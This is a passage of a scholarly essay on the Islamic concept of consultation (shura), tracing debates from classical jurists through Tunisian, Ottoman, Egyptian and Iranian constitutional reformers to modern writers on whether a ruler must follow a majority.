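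Jurists disagreed about whether a ruler who failed to consult had to be removed. Al-Nawawi claimed that jurists agreed on something close to the opposite. Ibn 'Arafa, a Maliki, pointed out that most Sunni jurists did not require the removal of a ruler who openly committed grave sins. He considered failure to consult a lesser fault, and reasoned that it could not require removal either.

Ibn 'Ashur, writing in the twentieth century, defended Ibn 'Atiyya. Al-Raysuni reports that he replied that a sinner harms only himself, while a ruler who consults nobody endangers the whole community. This answer works well for private sins such as drinking, but less well for a ruler who steals or kills, since those sins also harm others and jurists were still reluctant to remove him. Ibn 'Ashur added that the Maliki school regards consultation as a binding duty, by which he meant that the ruler must ask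 for advice.

Al-Qurtubi preserved a more practical text by Ibn Khuwayz Mindad, a Maliki who lived in Iraq around the year 1000. He said that rulers must consult, and he matched advisers to subjects:

| Subject | Whom the ruler must consult |
|---|---|
| Points the ruler does not know, and religious questions that perplex him | Scholars |
| War | The leading men of the army |
| The general interests of the people | The leading men of the people |
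| The interests and development of the country | Leading secretaries, ministers and governors |

The table bases consultation on expertise, so a general is not consulted about taxes merely because he is important, nor a scholar about where to place the cavalry. It also divides the advisers into four groups that need never meet, and a ruler who hears them separately faces no assembly that could outvote him. Ibn Khuwayz Mindad gives no rule for resolving disagreements within or between groups.

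Al-Qurtubi's description of a good adviser also suggests that he was not thinking of advisers as a check on power. He says an adviser on religious questions should be learned and pious, and one on worldly questions should be intelligent, experienced and fond of the man asking.

Jurists also disagreed about how much the duty to consult covered. Al-Dawudi, an early Maliki scholar whom al-Raysuni quotes, said that anyone who thought the Prophet consulted his Companions about legal rulings was plainly ignorant. Ibn Hajar, a fifteenth-century authority on hadith, thought this too sweeping and gave a counterexample. A verse had told believers to give alms before speaking privately with the Prophet. The Prophet asked 'Ali how much the gift should be and suggested a dinar, a gold coin. 'Ali suggested a grain of barley. The Prophet told him he was ungenerous, but a new verse then excused people who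 could not give. If the report is sound, the Prophet consulted a Companion about the content of a religious obligation, though revelation supplied the final answer.

### Who decides after the advice

Al-Tabari (d. 923), who wrote the most influential early commentary on the Qur'an, interpreted the second half of 3:159 to mean that once the Prophet had made up his mind, he was to carry out what God had commanded, whether or not it agreed with his Companions' advice. This reading assumes that God guided the Prophet, so it does not automatically apply to a sultan.

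Ibn 'Atiyya's comment on the same words is more useful because it covers anyone who consults. He says that consultation rests on differences of opinion. The person consulting examines these differences and, when God has guided him to one of the opinions, resolves on it and carries it out, trusting in God. Al-Qurtubi repeats this and adds that the person consulting should look for the opinion closest to the Qur'an and the Prophet's example, if he can. So Ibn 'Atiyya, who famously called for the removal of rulers who do not consult, also let the ruler choose among the opinions he heard, including a minority view.

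The Hanbali jurist Ibn Taymiyya, who died in 1328, gave the fullest instructions. He set them out in *al-Siyasa al-shar'iyya*, a short handbook on government, at a time when the Mamluks, a military elite of slave origin, ruled Egypt and Syria. He begins by saying that no one in authority can do without consultation, since God ordered even the Prophet to practise it. The ruler then proceeds as follows:

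1. He puts the matter to his advisers.
2. If one of them shows him that the Qur'an, the Prophet's example or the consensus of Muslims requires a certain answer, he must follow it. He may not obey anyone who says otherwise, however great that person is in religion or in the world.
3. If Muslims have disagreed about the matter, he draws out each adviser's opinion together with the reason for it.
4. He acts on whichever opinion most resembles the Qur'an and the Prophet's example.

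Ibn Taymiyya based the last step on Qur'an 4:59, which tells believers to refer their disputes to God and the Messenger. His procedure constrains the ruler, who has to ask for reasons and cannot choose an opinion because it suits him. If a single adviser cites a clear text, the ruler has to follow it even if all the others disagree. But no step depends on how many advisers hold an opinion, and the ruler himself judges which opinion is closest to the Qur'an and the Prophet's example.

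Ibn al-Qayyim, Ibn Taymiyya's best-known pupil, preserved a story, retold by al-Raysuni, that shows how such a procedure might work. The Companions disagreed about whether a couple must wash completely after intercourse if the man has not ejaculated. 'Umar assembled the Emigrants and the Supporters, and all but Mu'adh and 'Ali told him that washing was unnecessary. At 'Ali's suggestion, 'Umar asked the Prophet's widows. Hafsa did not know, but 'A'isha said that washing was required, and 'Umar enforced her answer. Al-Raysuni uses the story to show that consultation led the community to near unanimity, and in the end it did. But before 'A'isha spoke, the majority thought washing was unnecessary, and 'Umar did not treat the matter as settled. The question was about what the Prophet had taught, which a witness can answer, so the story does not show that a ruler may prefer two advisers to fifty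 about a tax or a military campaign.

Verse 42:38 might have produced a different rule, since it describes a group managing its own affairs. Al-Zamakhshari linked it to the Supporters. He wrote that before the Prophet came to live among them, they used to meet when something concerned them all, and nobody acted on his own opinion until they had agreed. Consultation was binding in this account, but the Supporters had no ruler above them and decided by general agreement, not majority vote. Al-Zamakhshari did not treat their custom as a limit on caliphs.

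### Whether early jurists discussed only the Prophet

Al-Raysuni argues that these opinions should carry less weight because early scholars discussed the evidence for binding or advisory consultation only in connection with the Prophet. If he is right, they never really considered whether a majority could bind an ordinary ruler, and modern Muslims are free to decide the question afresh.

His claim is true of some important texts. Al-Tabari's gloss, al-Jassas's reply and the comparison with a bride all concern a man whom Muslims had a religious duty to obey. But al-Shafi'i discusses ordinary judges elsewhere in *al-Umm*. A judge should consult, he says, because an adviser may point out something he has overlooked or tell him of a report he does not know. Yet even a more learned adviser has to persuade him. The judge may not adopt an opinion simply because the adviser holds it, since God has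 given no one that standing after the Prophet.

Al-Shafi'i's followers also applied consultation to judges. The eleventh-century scholar al-Bayhaqi placed the story of the prisoners of Badr in a chapter on how judges should behave, which appears online as Hadith Unlocked's *65. Etiquettes of Judements*.

Other writers addressed rulers directly. Ibn Taymiyya wrote his procedure for whoever holds authority. Al-Tartushi, a Maliki who wrote a book of advice for kings in the early twelfth century, told his reader that he could still seek counsel about a plan he was determined to carry out. His model was Abraham, who consulted his son about a command he already intended to obey. Al-Raysuni quotes this passage, and he also summarises the early scholars as saying that a "ruler or leader" relies in the end on his own assessment. Both the passage and the summary are hard to reconcile with his claim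 that they discussed only the Prophet.

These writers asked whether a ruler should defer to an adviser, or which of several opinions he should choose. They had no elected council in mind, so they did not ask whether one could outvote him. Their texts are good evidence that they left the decision to the ruler, but much weaker evidence of what they would have thought of a parliament.

Al-Shafi'i's remarks on judges also explain why so many jurists came to the same conclusion. A mujtahid must answer to God for his ruling, so if he has examined the evidence and believes one answer is right, he does wrong by ruling the other way because his colleagues prefer it. On this view, the final decision is his responsibility, and he may not hand it to a majority.

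Al-Raysuni objects that this principle concerns scholarly opinions, which other people may accept or reject. A ruler who is a mujtahid can still believe he is right and defend his view in public while the state enforces the majority's decision. This distinction between holding a view and enforcing it is sensible for legislation, and cabinet ministers who lose a vote regularly work within it. But al-Shafi'i did not limit the principle to opinions that people may reject. He forbade judges to defer, even though their verdicts bind the parties whether they accept them or not.

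Al-Jassas, a Hanafi, Ibn 'Atiyya, a Maliki, al-Shafi'i, who founded his own school, and Ibn Taymiyya, a Hanbali, each let the person who consulted decide. Some modern websites say that whole schools of law made consultation binding, but there is little support for this in the legal texts. The mistake probably comes partly from the double meaning of "binding", since Malikis did say that rulers have a binding duty to consult. Ahmad Kutty, the Toronto scholar who wrote IslamOnline's fatwa on leaders who act against a consultation, says that a leader who abandons its decision for his own whims betrays the community's trust. He cites the Qur'an and the Prophet but no classical jurist or school, so his modern argument is not evidence of what any school taught before 1500.

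### Rulers who did not know the law

The rule that a learned ruler must follow his own legal reasoning cannot apply to an unlearned ruler, who has none. Al-Juwayni (d. 1085), a Shafi'i theologian from Nishapur in Iran, worked out the consequences in the *Ghiyathi*, which he wrote for Nizam al-Mulk, the chief minister of the Seljuk sultans. By then the caliph in Baghdad had little power left, and the Seljuks, a Turkish military dynasty, governed in his name.

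Al-Juwayni wanted the imam to be a mujtahid, because everyone else has to follow him, and a man who depends on others for his legal opinions is himself a follower. When such an imam chooses between disputed views, his choice settles the matter for the public. If a sultan lacks this training, he wrote that the scholars are the ones to follow, and the sultan enforces their rulings. Al-Juwayni compared such a sultan to a king living in the time of a prophet, who keeps his throne but has to act on what the prophet tells him.

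Of all the classical Sunni arguments, al-Juwayni's comes closest to making consultation binding. He presents the untrained ruler as a departure from the ideal, but very few sultans after him were mujtahids. If he was right, almost every ruler in the later Middle Ages had a duty to obey the scholars on questions of law. Some modern writers have based theories of consultation on the ruler's competence, and al-Juwayni's argument is a real precedent for them.

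Al-Juwayni's reason applies only to matters in which scholars know more than the sultan, so it gives them no special claim to decide when to attack a fortress. It also bases their authority on their learning rather than their number, so it does not require a sultan to follow the majority when scholars disagree. Because the sultan commanded the army, a scholar he ignored could tell him that he was sinning but could not make him stop.

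Some Ibadis tried to make such a duty a condition of the ruler's appointment. The Ibadis, a branch of Islam that is neither Sunni nor Shi'i, grew out of a moderate wing of the Kharijites and elected their imams. In the 780s, the founder of an Ibadi state in Tahert, in what is now Algeria, died and a council chose his son 'Abd al-Wahhab as imam. According to the Ibadi chronicles, one of the council's members, Ibn Fandin, wanted the new imam to promise that he would decide nothing without a regular assembly. Others answered that an imam owes obedience to the Qur'an, the Prophet's example and the practice of his righteous predecessors, and that nobody may add conditions. The two sides asked Ibadi scholars in the east to arbitrate, and the scholars replied that the appointment was valid and the condition void. Ibn Fandin rebelled and was killed.

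The chroniclers belonged to the side that won, so they may have made Ibn Fandin's demand look more like a pretext than it was. Still, they agree that in the eighth century someone proposed a standing council with a veto over the ruler, and that leading scholars considered and rejected it.

Ibadis in Oman later accepted something similar for one kind of ruler. The historian John Wilkinson describes how they distinguished a strong imam, who had the learning to act on his own judgment, from a weak (*da'if*) one, who did not. Electors could choose a weak imam, who might be an excellent soldier, on condition that he acted only with the scholars' consent.

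This arrangement rests on nearly the same reasoning as al-Juwayni's, but it works through the bay'a, the contract that puts an imam in office. Al-Juwayni's sultan owes obedience because he is ignorant, whether or not he has promised anything. The weak imam has accepted the condition, and if he breaks it, the electors can say he has broken the contract. This is a case of binding consultation, and it shows that jurists could make consent a condition of rule. But they did so narrowly, because a strong imam took office without this condition, and a weak one needed the consent of scholars, not the public.

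Omani scholars also claimed the power to depose an imam, and sometimes used it. In 886 a group of them forced out the elderly al-Salt ibn Malik, who had ruled for more than thirty years. They said he was physically too weak to govern, so his removal had nothing to do with consultation. Others denied that the group had the right to remove him. The quarrel led to civil war, outside invasion and generations of argument among Omani jurists.

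### Why no institution enforced the duty

Medieval Muslim states had ministries, treasuries, courts and postal services. Al-Raysuni argues that consultation declined after the first four caliphs mainly because, with a few exceptions, nobody set up similar institutions for it. This does not explain why they were missing for so long.

Classical jurists left the last word with the ruler partly because their theory assigned enforcement to no one in particular. No rule specified who summoned those who loosen and bind, or how they voted. Al-Mawardi's treatise on government lists ten duties of the caliph, from defending the frontiers to appointing reliable officials, and consultation is not among them. He does tell an army commander to consult men of judgment when in difficulty, so the omission was not for lack of interest in consultation.

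Jurists also feared civil war. The wars among the Companions had split the community, and most Sunni jurists concluded that a bad ruler did less harm than a rebellion against him. Ibn 'Arafa's objection to Ibn 'Atiyya came from this doctrine. If nobody may remove a ruler for failing to consult, the duty to consult depends on his conscience and on advisers brave enough to appeal to it. Some of this tradition survives. *Shura (Consultation) and Democracy* (2012), an essay on the website of the Mauritanian jurist Abdallah bin Bayyah, contrasts consultation with open condemnation of a ruler, which can end in fighting.

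From the tenth century, commanders who had won power with their own troops held it in most Muslim states. They had little reason to create a council that could refuse them, and the scholars had no soldiers to force them to.

The same essay distinguishes consultation about government from consultation among jurists about the law. Jurists debated rulings among themselves without the ruler, and continued to do so when political consultation failed. The essay presents this independence as the great success of the system, because it protected the law from bad rulers. That view has considerable merit. In 833 the caliph al-Ma'mun began to interrogate scholars and judges about whether God had created the Qur'an, and punished some who gave the wrong answer. After that, scholars had good reason to keep their debates out of the palace. But this independence also meant that the people best able to tell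 a ruler he was wrong often avoided him, while those who stayed near him could usually be dismissed whenever he chose.

Where rulers did set up regular consultation, it depended on their own choice. 'Umar ibn 'Abd al-'Aziz, who later became caliph and whom many Muslims rank with the first four, became governor of Medina in the early eighth century. Al-Raysuni reports that he called in ten of the city's jurists and told them he did not want to decide anything without their agreement, or that of whichever of them was present. This was a stricter commitment than almost any jurist would later require, but it did not oblige the governors who followed or the caliph who had appointed him, who recalled him in 712.

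Consultation was more durable in the courts of Muslim Spain, where the authorities appointed jurists as official consultants and judges routinely asked for their written opinions in difficult cases. The office lasted for centuries, and collections of these opinions survive. Ibn 'Atiyya was a judge in this system when he wrote that a ruler who failed to consult must be removed.

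## How consultation became an argument for parliaments, 1860 to 1925

Classical jurists had told rulers to consult but had given nobody the power to make them do it. In the 1860s a few Muslim officials and journalists began to argue that an assembly could have that power, and that European parliaments showed how it might work. European states and banks were gaining control over Muslim countries, and the reformers thought that unchecked rulers had let this happen by borrowing recklessly and governing badly. To make their case, they had to show that a command to consult, addressed to one man, justified a standing body that could refuse him.

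### Khayr al-Din and the Tunisian constitution

In 1857 the bey, the hereditary governor of the Ottoman province of Tunisia, had a Jewish subject executed for insulting Islam. European consuls protested, French warships arrived, and the bey issued a Fundamental Pact that promised security and equality before the law to people of every religion. His successor, Muhammad al-Sadiq, added a constitution in 1861, usually counted as the first in a Muslim country.

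The constitution created a Supreme Council of sixty members, whom the bey appointed. New laws and taxes needed the council's consent, while the bey commanded the army and chose the ministers. He had to swear to uphold the constitution before he received the pledge of allegiance, and he forfeited his throne if he deliberately violated the constitution. Ibadi scholars had declared a similar condition void in Ibn Fandin's time.

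Khayr al-Din al-Tunisi, who came to Tunis as a slave and became a minister, presided over the council until he resigned in 1862 after quarrelling with the chief minister. In 1864 the government doubled the poll tax, and the tribes of the interior rebelled, wanting to be rid of the new courts as well as the tax. The bey suspended the constitution and never restored it, and few of the rebels had reason to regret losing a council of notables that had not protected them.

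Khayr al-Din wrote *The Surest Path* (1867) while he was out of office. The extract translated by Kurzman in *Modernist Islam, 1840-1940* begins with the familiar argument that God's command to the Prophet to consult set a duty for later rulers. That duty gave advisers no power.

Khayr al-Din also argued that people need a ruler to restrain them from harming one another, but that a ruler whom nobody restrains will harm them himself. Religious law ought to restrain him, but someone must enforce it when he breaks it. Since every adult Muslim who knows that an act is forbidden has a duty to resist it, he reasoned, scholars and notables must resist a king who breaks the law. He told a story in which 'Umar asked a congregation to correct him, a man promised to do so with swords, and 'Umar thanked God for him. In Europe, he wrote, councils and a free press restrain rulers. Muslim kings fear those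 who resist evil just as European kings fear their councils, and in both cases the purpose is to hold the state accountable.

He therefore compared the deputies in a European chamber to those who loosen and bind. He admitted that nobody had elected the latter, but thought this did not matter, because resisting wrong is a collective duty that some people can perform for everyone. In his view, the assembly supervises the government while the ruler continues to govern.

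The argument from a duty to resist forbidden acts works best against a ruler who breaks the law. That duty does not clearly entitle a council to refuse a tax or foreign loan that is lawful but ruinous.

His colleague Ibn Abi al-Diyaf, in *Consult them in the matter* (published in English in 2005), divided governments into three kinds, absolute, republican and limited by law. He ruled out a republic because Muslims are obliged to have an imam, which left a monarchy limited by law.

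Khayr al-Din blamed the failure of reform partly on scholars who knew nothing of the outside world and partly on statesmen who pretended to know nothing of it because despotism suited them. Yet as prime minister of Tunisia from 1873 to 1877, he reformed taxation and schooling but did not restore the constitution.

### Namik Kemal and the Ottoman constitution

Namik Kemal belonged to the Young Ottomans, a group of writers who wanted a constitution for the whole empire. In July 1868, while in exile in London, he published an article titled "And seek their counsel in the matter", the command in 3:159. The article makes little use of the verse and relies much more on the bay'a.

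Kemal began with a rule of Islamic law. If the people of a town appoint their own judge, his judgments are invalid, because the right to appoint judges belongs to the government. But if they pledge allegiance to a new sultan or caliph, he takes office and the old one loses it, because the imamate belongs to the community. Kemal inferred that a monarch's only right to govern is the authority the community has delegated to him.

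Kemal then argued that a community may not give one man permanent absolute rule, or the power to make laws, even if it wishes to. He held that an individual has no right to wrong himself, the public has no right to violate the rights of individuals, and no generation may make arrangements that harm the next. He compared the state to a person, with lawmaking as its will and the execution of the laws as its actions. If the same men hold both powers, he argued, nothing restrains them, so a council of the community has to make the laws.

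Khayr al-Din had wanted notables who would stop a ruler from doing wrong, whereas Kemal took the power to legislate away from the ruler entirely. Kemal also saw little need for a special class of people who loosen and bind, since he required only that a deputy be an adult.

The sultan kept his throne, the executive power and the caliphate. Kemal described him as charged with kingship but not its owner, and the Qur'an gives the title of owner to God. Daily Sabah (2018) quotes Kemal as saying, "We always want the Family of Osman. We always want the constitutional order." Osman founded the Ottoman dynasty. In later articles Kemal took the French constitution of 1852 as his model, a surprising choice, since Napoleon III had written it to keep most of the power for himself.

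Much of Kemal's case was practical. He asked whether the government could have raised its internal debt from 22 million to 40 million liras if deputies had been watching. Farmers had refused free cotton seed because they assumed nothing good could come from the state. Foreign powers intervened whenever Christian subjects complained of oppression, and he thought they would lose that excuse once those subjects had their own deputies. His opponents asked how people who spoke seventy-two languages could sit in one assembly. He answered that provincial councils with members of every denomination already debated in Turkish.

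Kemal later joined the commission that prepared the constitution of December 1876, which created an elected chamber and an appointed senate to vote on laws and the budget. The sultan, Abdülhamid II, appointed and dismissed the ministers, could refuse any bill and could dissolve the chamber. Article 113 also let him exile anyone the police reported as a danger to the state. In February 1877, before parliament first met, he used it to banish Midhat Pasha, the grand vizier who had led the work on the constitution. Kemal was also arrested soon afterwards, and spent most of his remaining years in exile on the Aegean islands.

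The deputies were less docile than the sultan had hoped. During a disastrous war with Russia they criticised his ministers and generals, and in February 1878 he sent them home. He never repealed the constitution, but he did not summon parliament again for thirty years.

A revolt of army officers forced him to do so in 1908. In April 1909, after a failed uprising against the new regime, parliament deposed him with the help of a fatwa from the empire's highest religious official. Jurists had said that those who loosen and bind could in theory depose a ruler, and an assembly had now done it. The deputies then amended the constitution so that ministers answered to the chamber and the sultan could no longer dissolve it at will.

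### 'Abduh, Rida and those who loosen and bind

Muhammad 'Abduh, the most influential Egyptian reformer of his time, was less sure that Muslims were ready for parliaments. In an 1881 article, which Kurzman also includes, he warned that a people who open lawmaking to everyone too early fall prey to special interests and endless quarrels. He thought the French had obtained a republic because their ideas and habits had changed first.

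Events in Egypt did little to reassure 'Abduh. An assembly won the right to vote on part of the budget early in 1882, but Britain occupied the country that September, and the authorities exiled him for supporting the nationalists. The British replaced the assembly with a council that could give an opinion on bills but not block them. By 1899 he was back in Egypt, sitting on that council and writing that a just despot might prepare the East for self-government in fifteen years, though he did not explain who would remove a despot who became unjust.

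'Abduh's lectures on the Qur'an from these years contain a much stronger theory of assemblies. His pupil Rashid Rida, a Syrian who had moved to Cairo, wrote them up for his journal *al-Manar* and continued the commentary after 'Abduh died in 1905. It is sometimes hard to tell whose views a passage expresses. Amir (2021) credits Rida with a far more systematic doctrine of law and politics than 'Abduh attempted.

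'Abduh thought neither of the verses usually cited was the best basis for consultative government. He said verse 42:38 proves at most that consultation is praiseworthy. Verse 3:159 does impose a duty on the ruler, but 'Abduh asked what happens if the ruler neglects it and nobody can make him comply. He preferred 3:104, which tells believers to have among them a group that calls people to good, commands what is right and forbids what is wrong. Khayr al-Din had connected the same duty with European councils, but 'Abduh read the verse as requiring a united and powerful body with authority over rulers as well as subjects.

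The powers of this body came from another verse, 4:59, which tells believers to obey God, the Messenger and "those in authority among you". Many commentators took these to be rulers, scholars, or both. 'Abduh said that after long thought he had concluded that they were those who loosen and bind, meaning the rulers, scholars, army commanders and other leaders to whom people turn in their common affairs. He held that if these people agree on a matter of public interest, everyone must obey them, provided that they are Muslims, deliberate freely, and do not contradict God's command or a firmly established practice of the Prophet. Worship and belief are outside their authority.

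Under this reading, the ruler is only one of those in authority, and their agreement binds him too. Rida updated the list to include merchants, party leaders and newspaper editors, and treated a modern chamber of deputies as a way to assemble such people. He required free elections. He held that deputies who owed their seats to government pressure did not legally represent the community, so Muslims had no duty to obey them.

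An election can still produce an assembly quite unlike the one 'Abduh described, whose members have authority because people already follow them. Deputies get their authority by winning a vote, and a respected scholar may lose to a landlord who owns the village. The theory also deals mainly with cases where the leaders agree. For disputes, Rida turned to the rest of verse 4:59, as Ibn Taymiyya had done.

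The older gloss on Qur'an 3:159 was that the Prophet heard advice and then resolved on whatever he wished. The commentary openly departs from this, reading the verse to mean that he resolved to carry out what the consultation had favoured. Rida and 'Abduh also explained why the Prophet had left no rules for an assembly. They argued that conditions differ from place to place, that later Muslims would have treated any temporary rules as part of the religion, and that he would not have been consulting if he had laid down the rules himself.

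Rida tried to apply some of this in 1920, when he became president of the Syrian congress that had proclaimed Faysal king. Faysal objected to making his ministers answerable to the congress. By his own account, Rida reminded Faysal that the congress had made him king. French troops occupied Damascus in July and ended both the kingdom and the congress.

Rashid Rida's book *The Caliphate or the Supreme Imamate* (1922–23) appeared while Turkey's new assembly was dismantling the Ottoman monarchy. Rida wrote that God had entrusted lawmaking on worldly matters to the community, which exercises it through consultation among its people of knowledge, judgment and leadership. In his account, they choose the caliph and may depose him. Where no religious text decides a matter, the caliph must consult them rather than govern by his own preference. He keeps executive power and the religious leadership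 of Muslims, and his subjects owe him obedience in everything lawful.

Rida also kept the classical requirement that the caliph be a mujtahid, and he wanted trained jurists among the lawmakers. He knew that very few people qualified, so he proposed a school to train them. The Turkish assembly abolished the caliphate in March 1924, before anyone could build the school.

*Democracy in Islamic Political Thought* explains that by then, the European democracies that earlier reformers had admired were ruling much of the Arab world. Limiting a Muslim king seemed less urgent when a French general or a British high commissioner held the real power.

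### Iran and the absent Imam

Most Iranians are Twelver Shi'is, who believe that God appointed twelve infallible Imams to lead the community. They believe that the last Imam disappeared in 874 and that, strictly, nobody else is entitled to rule until he returns. A Sunni reformer could say that the community gave a caliph his power and could therefore limit it, but a Shi'i reformer had to explain why the community should regulate an office that belonged to the Imam.

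In the summer of 1906, about 12,000 protesters camped in the garden of the British legation in Tehran, and the shah agreed to a parliament. According to *Persian Constitutional Revolution*, the first elections produced 156 members, drawn heavily from Tehran and the merchant class. They met in October as the National Consultative Assembly, or Majles. The dying shah signed a constitution modeled on Belgium's before the end of the year.

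Fazlullah Nuri, the leading jurist in Tehran, at first supported the Majles on the understanding that it would be an Islamic institution. *NURI, Ḥājj Shaikh FAŻL-ALLĀH*, the historian Vanessa Martin's entry in Encyclopaedia Iranica, describes how he changed his mind. In 1907 he drafted an article that would have sent every bill to a council of senior mujtahids before it could become law. The Majles accepted the idea but changed how the council would be appointed. Leading scholars would submit twenty names, and the deputies would choose at least five. This version became Article 2 of the constitution's supplement. Nuri wanted the scholars alone to choose, because the deputies could choose lenient members.

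He soon turned against the whole enterprise. His main objections were these:

- Islamic law is perfect and covers every need of the people of Iran, so nobody may alter it to suit the age.
- Believers must obey God, the Prophet, the Imams and their deputies, and a parliament is none of these. In the Imam's absence his authority passes to the scholars.
- A majority vote has no standing as a source of authority in Shi'i law.
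- Muslims and non-Muslims have different rights in religious law, so a constitution may not make them equal.
- God left some acts merely permitted, and a parliament that commands or forbids them changes their status.

The last objection, that men may not legislate where God has, is the most radical. Nuri meant that God has already classified every act, including those He left open, so on a strict reading the Majles could not pass even a binding traffic rule. The same reasoning would seem to forbid a shah's decrees, but Nuri accepted customary law from the shah. He argued that government and religion were separate spheres and that the Majles, unlike the shah, did not respect the boundary.

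In June 1908 a new shah, Muhammad 'Ali, sent troops to shell the Majles. Browne's *Persian Revolution* devotes a chapter to the coup and the destruction of the first assembly. Nuri wrote a treatise to justify the coup. He said he wanted a constitution under religious law, with consultation and a monarch partly responsible to an assembly, but he never explained how it would work, and in practice he sided with the shah.

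Muhammad Husayn Na'ini, a jurist in the Shi'i seminary city of Najaf, published the fullest reply in 1909. In its introduction, translated as *Government in the Islamic Perspective*, he distinguishes two kinds of government. In the first, a prince treats the country as his property, much as a farmer treats his livestock. In the second, he is a steward with limited powers, and citizens may question him safely. Na'ini says the best guarantee of stewardship is an infallible Imam. Without one, a nation can achieve a pale likeness of that guarantee through a constitution that sets limits and penalties and an assembly that enforces them.

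Na'ini's central argument was that an absolute king usurps the Imam's office, the people's liberty, and God's attribute of answering to nobody. A constitution cannot return the office to the Imam, but it can end the other two wrongs. Na'ini compared the king to a man who has seized a religious endowment. If Muslims cannot remove the man, they must still stop him from squandering the income. Na'ini quoted the maxim that a man who cannot accomplish everything should not abandon everything.

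Na'ini's defence is ingenious because he does not have to claim that a parliament is the rightful government. Nor does he have to rely on 3:159, though elsewhere in the treatise he reads that verse as an order to consult the whole community about its political affairs. He can also answer Nuri's complaint that the Majles has no basis in Islamic law, since the shah had no better claim to rule and did more harm.

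Na'ini wrote that Sunnis, who rely on those who loosen and bind, could base an assembly on the community's choice alone. For Shi'is, he wrote, it also needed the approval of the jurists, who represent the Hidden Imam in general matters, though it was enough for some of them to sit in it or confirm its decisions. He held that the assembly supervises the ministers and must itself answer to every individual in the nation, or it would become an oligarchy. According to WikiShia, an online encyclopaedia of Shi'ism, he also accepted majority votes as a rational way to settle disputes and keep order. He answered the charge of inventing religion by arguing that a law is a forbidden innovation only if lawmakers present it as God's law.

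Na'ini's harshest criticism was of clerics who defended the shah. He wrote that religious tyrants are harder to remove than other tyrants because they control hearts rather than bodies. The passage is awkward for his own position, since he gave jurists a veto over parliament but no procedure for removing a jurist who abuses it.

Constitutionalist forces took Tehran in July 1909, deposed the shah, and tried and hanged Nuri. A second Majles met that year, but the government closed it in December 1911 when Russia threatened to occupy the capital. Successive governments largely ignored the council of mujtahids required by Article 2, so Nuri had some reason to distrust the article.

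*Na'ini, Mohammad Hosayn (1860–1936)* reports that Na'ini became disillusioned, withdrew his book and threw it into the Tigris. The story may be apocryphal, but he did turn away from constitutional politics and support the rise of Reza Khan, an army commander. In 1925 the Majles, the assembly that was supposed to restrain kings, helped Reza Khan become shah by voting to depose the old dynasty.

### The charge of reading Europe into the Qur'an

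Historians have often said that these writers started from European institutions, then looked for verses to support them. Albert Hourani wrote in *Arabic Thought in the Liberal Age* (1962) that in 'Abduh's line of thought, consultation gradually turned into parliamentary democracy and the consensus of scholars into public opinion.

Kemal's article contains good evidence for the charge. He quoted a saying of the Prophet, that the leader of a tribe is its servant, as a hint that rulers are public servants. Şükrü Hanioğlu, who translated the article, notes that Muslims had traditionally taken the saying to mean that a man of rank should be willing to do small favours for his inferiors. Kemal also argued against absolute monarchy by citing Qur'an 40:16, which says that the kingdom belongs to God. Hanioğlu points out that Kemal seems to have deliberately left out a word that shows the verse is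 about the Day of Judgment.

Some reformers argued that European politics had itself drawn on Islam. Na'ini claimed that Europeans had taken their political principles from Islamic books after the Crusades, so Muslims were only taking back what was theirs. The Turkish sociologist Ziya Gökalp, also in Kurzman's collection, called Protestantism a more or less Islamicised Christianity and credited it with the modern state. Neither offers much evidence, and it is hard to see why Europeans would have derived the idea of a parliament from the Qur'an when Muslim jurists had read it for centuries without doing so.

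Khayr al-Din's better answer was that Muslims may borrow a useful method from anyone. The Prophet dug a trench around Medina on the advice of Salman, a Persian, whose people defended their cities that way. Medieval theologians took logic from the Greeks. Khayr al-Din also quoted a fifteenth-century Maliki judge, al-Mawwaq, who saw no need to give up a permitted practice merely because non-Muslims shared it. Khayr al-Din observed that the people who refused European political reforms were happy to buy European clothes, furniture and weapons. openDemocracy's *Tunisi's dream, Erdogan's nightmare* adds that he drew on Ibn al-Qayyim, who held that any path that visibly leads to justice belongs to God's law.

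Rida was the most candid about Europe's influence. In 1907 he told readers of *al-Manar* not to pretend that they had learned constitutional government from the Qur'an and the first caliphs alone. Without Europe's example, he said, they would never have thought of it as part of Islam. If the Islamic sources had been enough, he argued, the scholars of Istanbul, Egypt and Morocco would have been the first to call for it, but most of them still supported one-man rule.

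His admission is less damaging than it seems, because people often notice something in a text only after events give them a reason to look. But the defence from borrowing shows only that Muslims may have a parliament, and that a ruler who swears to respect one must keep his oath. It does not show that God commanded a parliament, just as He did not command the trench. Reformers who wanted a parliament to be a religious duty still had to rely on their readings of 3:104, 3:159 and 4:59, which most earlier commentators had not shared.

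In 1925 an Egyptian judge, 'Ali 'Abd al-Raziq, argued in *Islam and the Foundations of Rule* that the Prophet had founded a religion and not a state, so Muslims could choose any political system, using reason and experience. Rida attacked the book, and the senior scholars of al-Azhar, the Cairo seminary, expelled its author from their ranks.

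## Must the ruler follow the majority? The modern arguments

The Ottoman caliphate ended in 1924, leaving no caliph for an assembly to restrain. Muslims who still wanted an Islamic state argued about how its future head should govern. Many of them belonged to new movements whose leaders had to decide how far to obey their own councils. Some of the most influential writers were unclear about whether a leader must follow the majority, or changed their minds.

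Hasan al-Banna, an Egyptian schoolteacher, founded the Muslim Brotherhood in 1928 and led it until his murder in 1949. Under one of the twenty principles he gave its members, the leader's opinion takes effect where no scriptural text applies or where a text allows several readings, as long as the opinion breaks no rule of religious law. This is close to the advisory view. But in an essay on government from the 1940s, al-Banna wrote that a ruler must consult the nation, respect its will and adopt what is sound in its opinions. He did not say who decides which opinions are sound, so the essay fits both the binding and advisory views.

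Abul A'la Mawdudi, who founded the Jamaat-e-Islami party in British India, changed his position. In a 1939 lecture he said that the head of an Islamic state could side with a minority of his council or disagree with all of it. Jaan Islam's *Abul A'la Maududi* accordingly describes the council in Mawdudi's theory as advisory. By the 1950s, when Pakistan was arguing over its constitution, Mawdudi held that the first caliphs could be trusted to overrule their advisers but that there were no longer any such men, so the executive had to follow the majority of the legislature. In his commentary on the Qur'an he added a textual reason, that consultation is meaningless if a man hears everyone and then does as he likes. The two reasons are hard to reconcile, because if the textual one is right, the first caliphs had no power to overrule their advisers.

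The Syrian scholar Muhammad Sa'id Ramadan al-Buti defended the advisory view in *Fiqh al-sira*, his study of the Prophet's life. In his discussion of Hudaybiyya, he wrote that a ruler consults others to learn what they know and to win their goodwill. If the ruler is not persuaded, he may act on his own opinion, provided it contradicts no scriptural text.

### Whose decision it is

Modern defenders of binding consultation usually begin with Qur'an 42:38, "their affair is consultation among them". Muhammad Asad argued that the phrase equates public business with consultation, so the community must elect an assembly with the power to legislate. Mawdudi pointed out that God does not say that believers "are consulted" about their affairs, a wording that would leave room for someone above them to decide. Al-Raysuni reasons that if the matter belongs to all of them from beginning to end, no one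 member may settle it without the group's consent.

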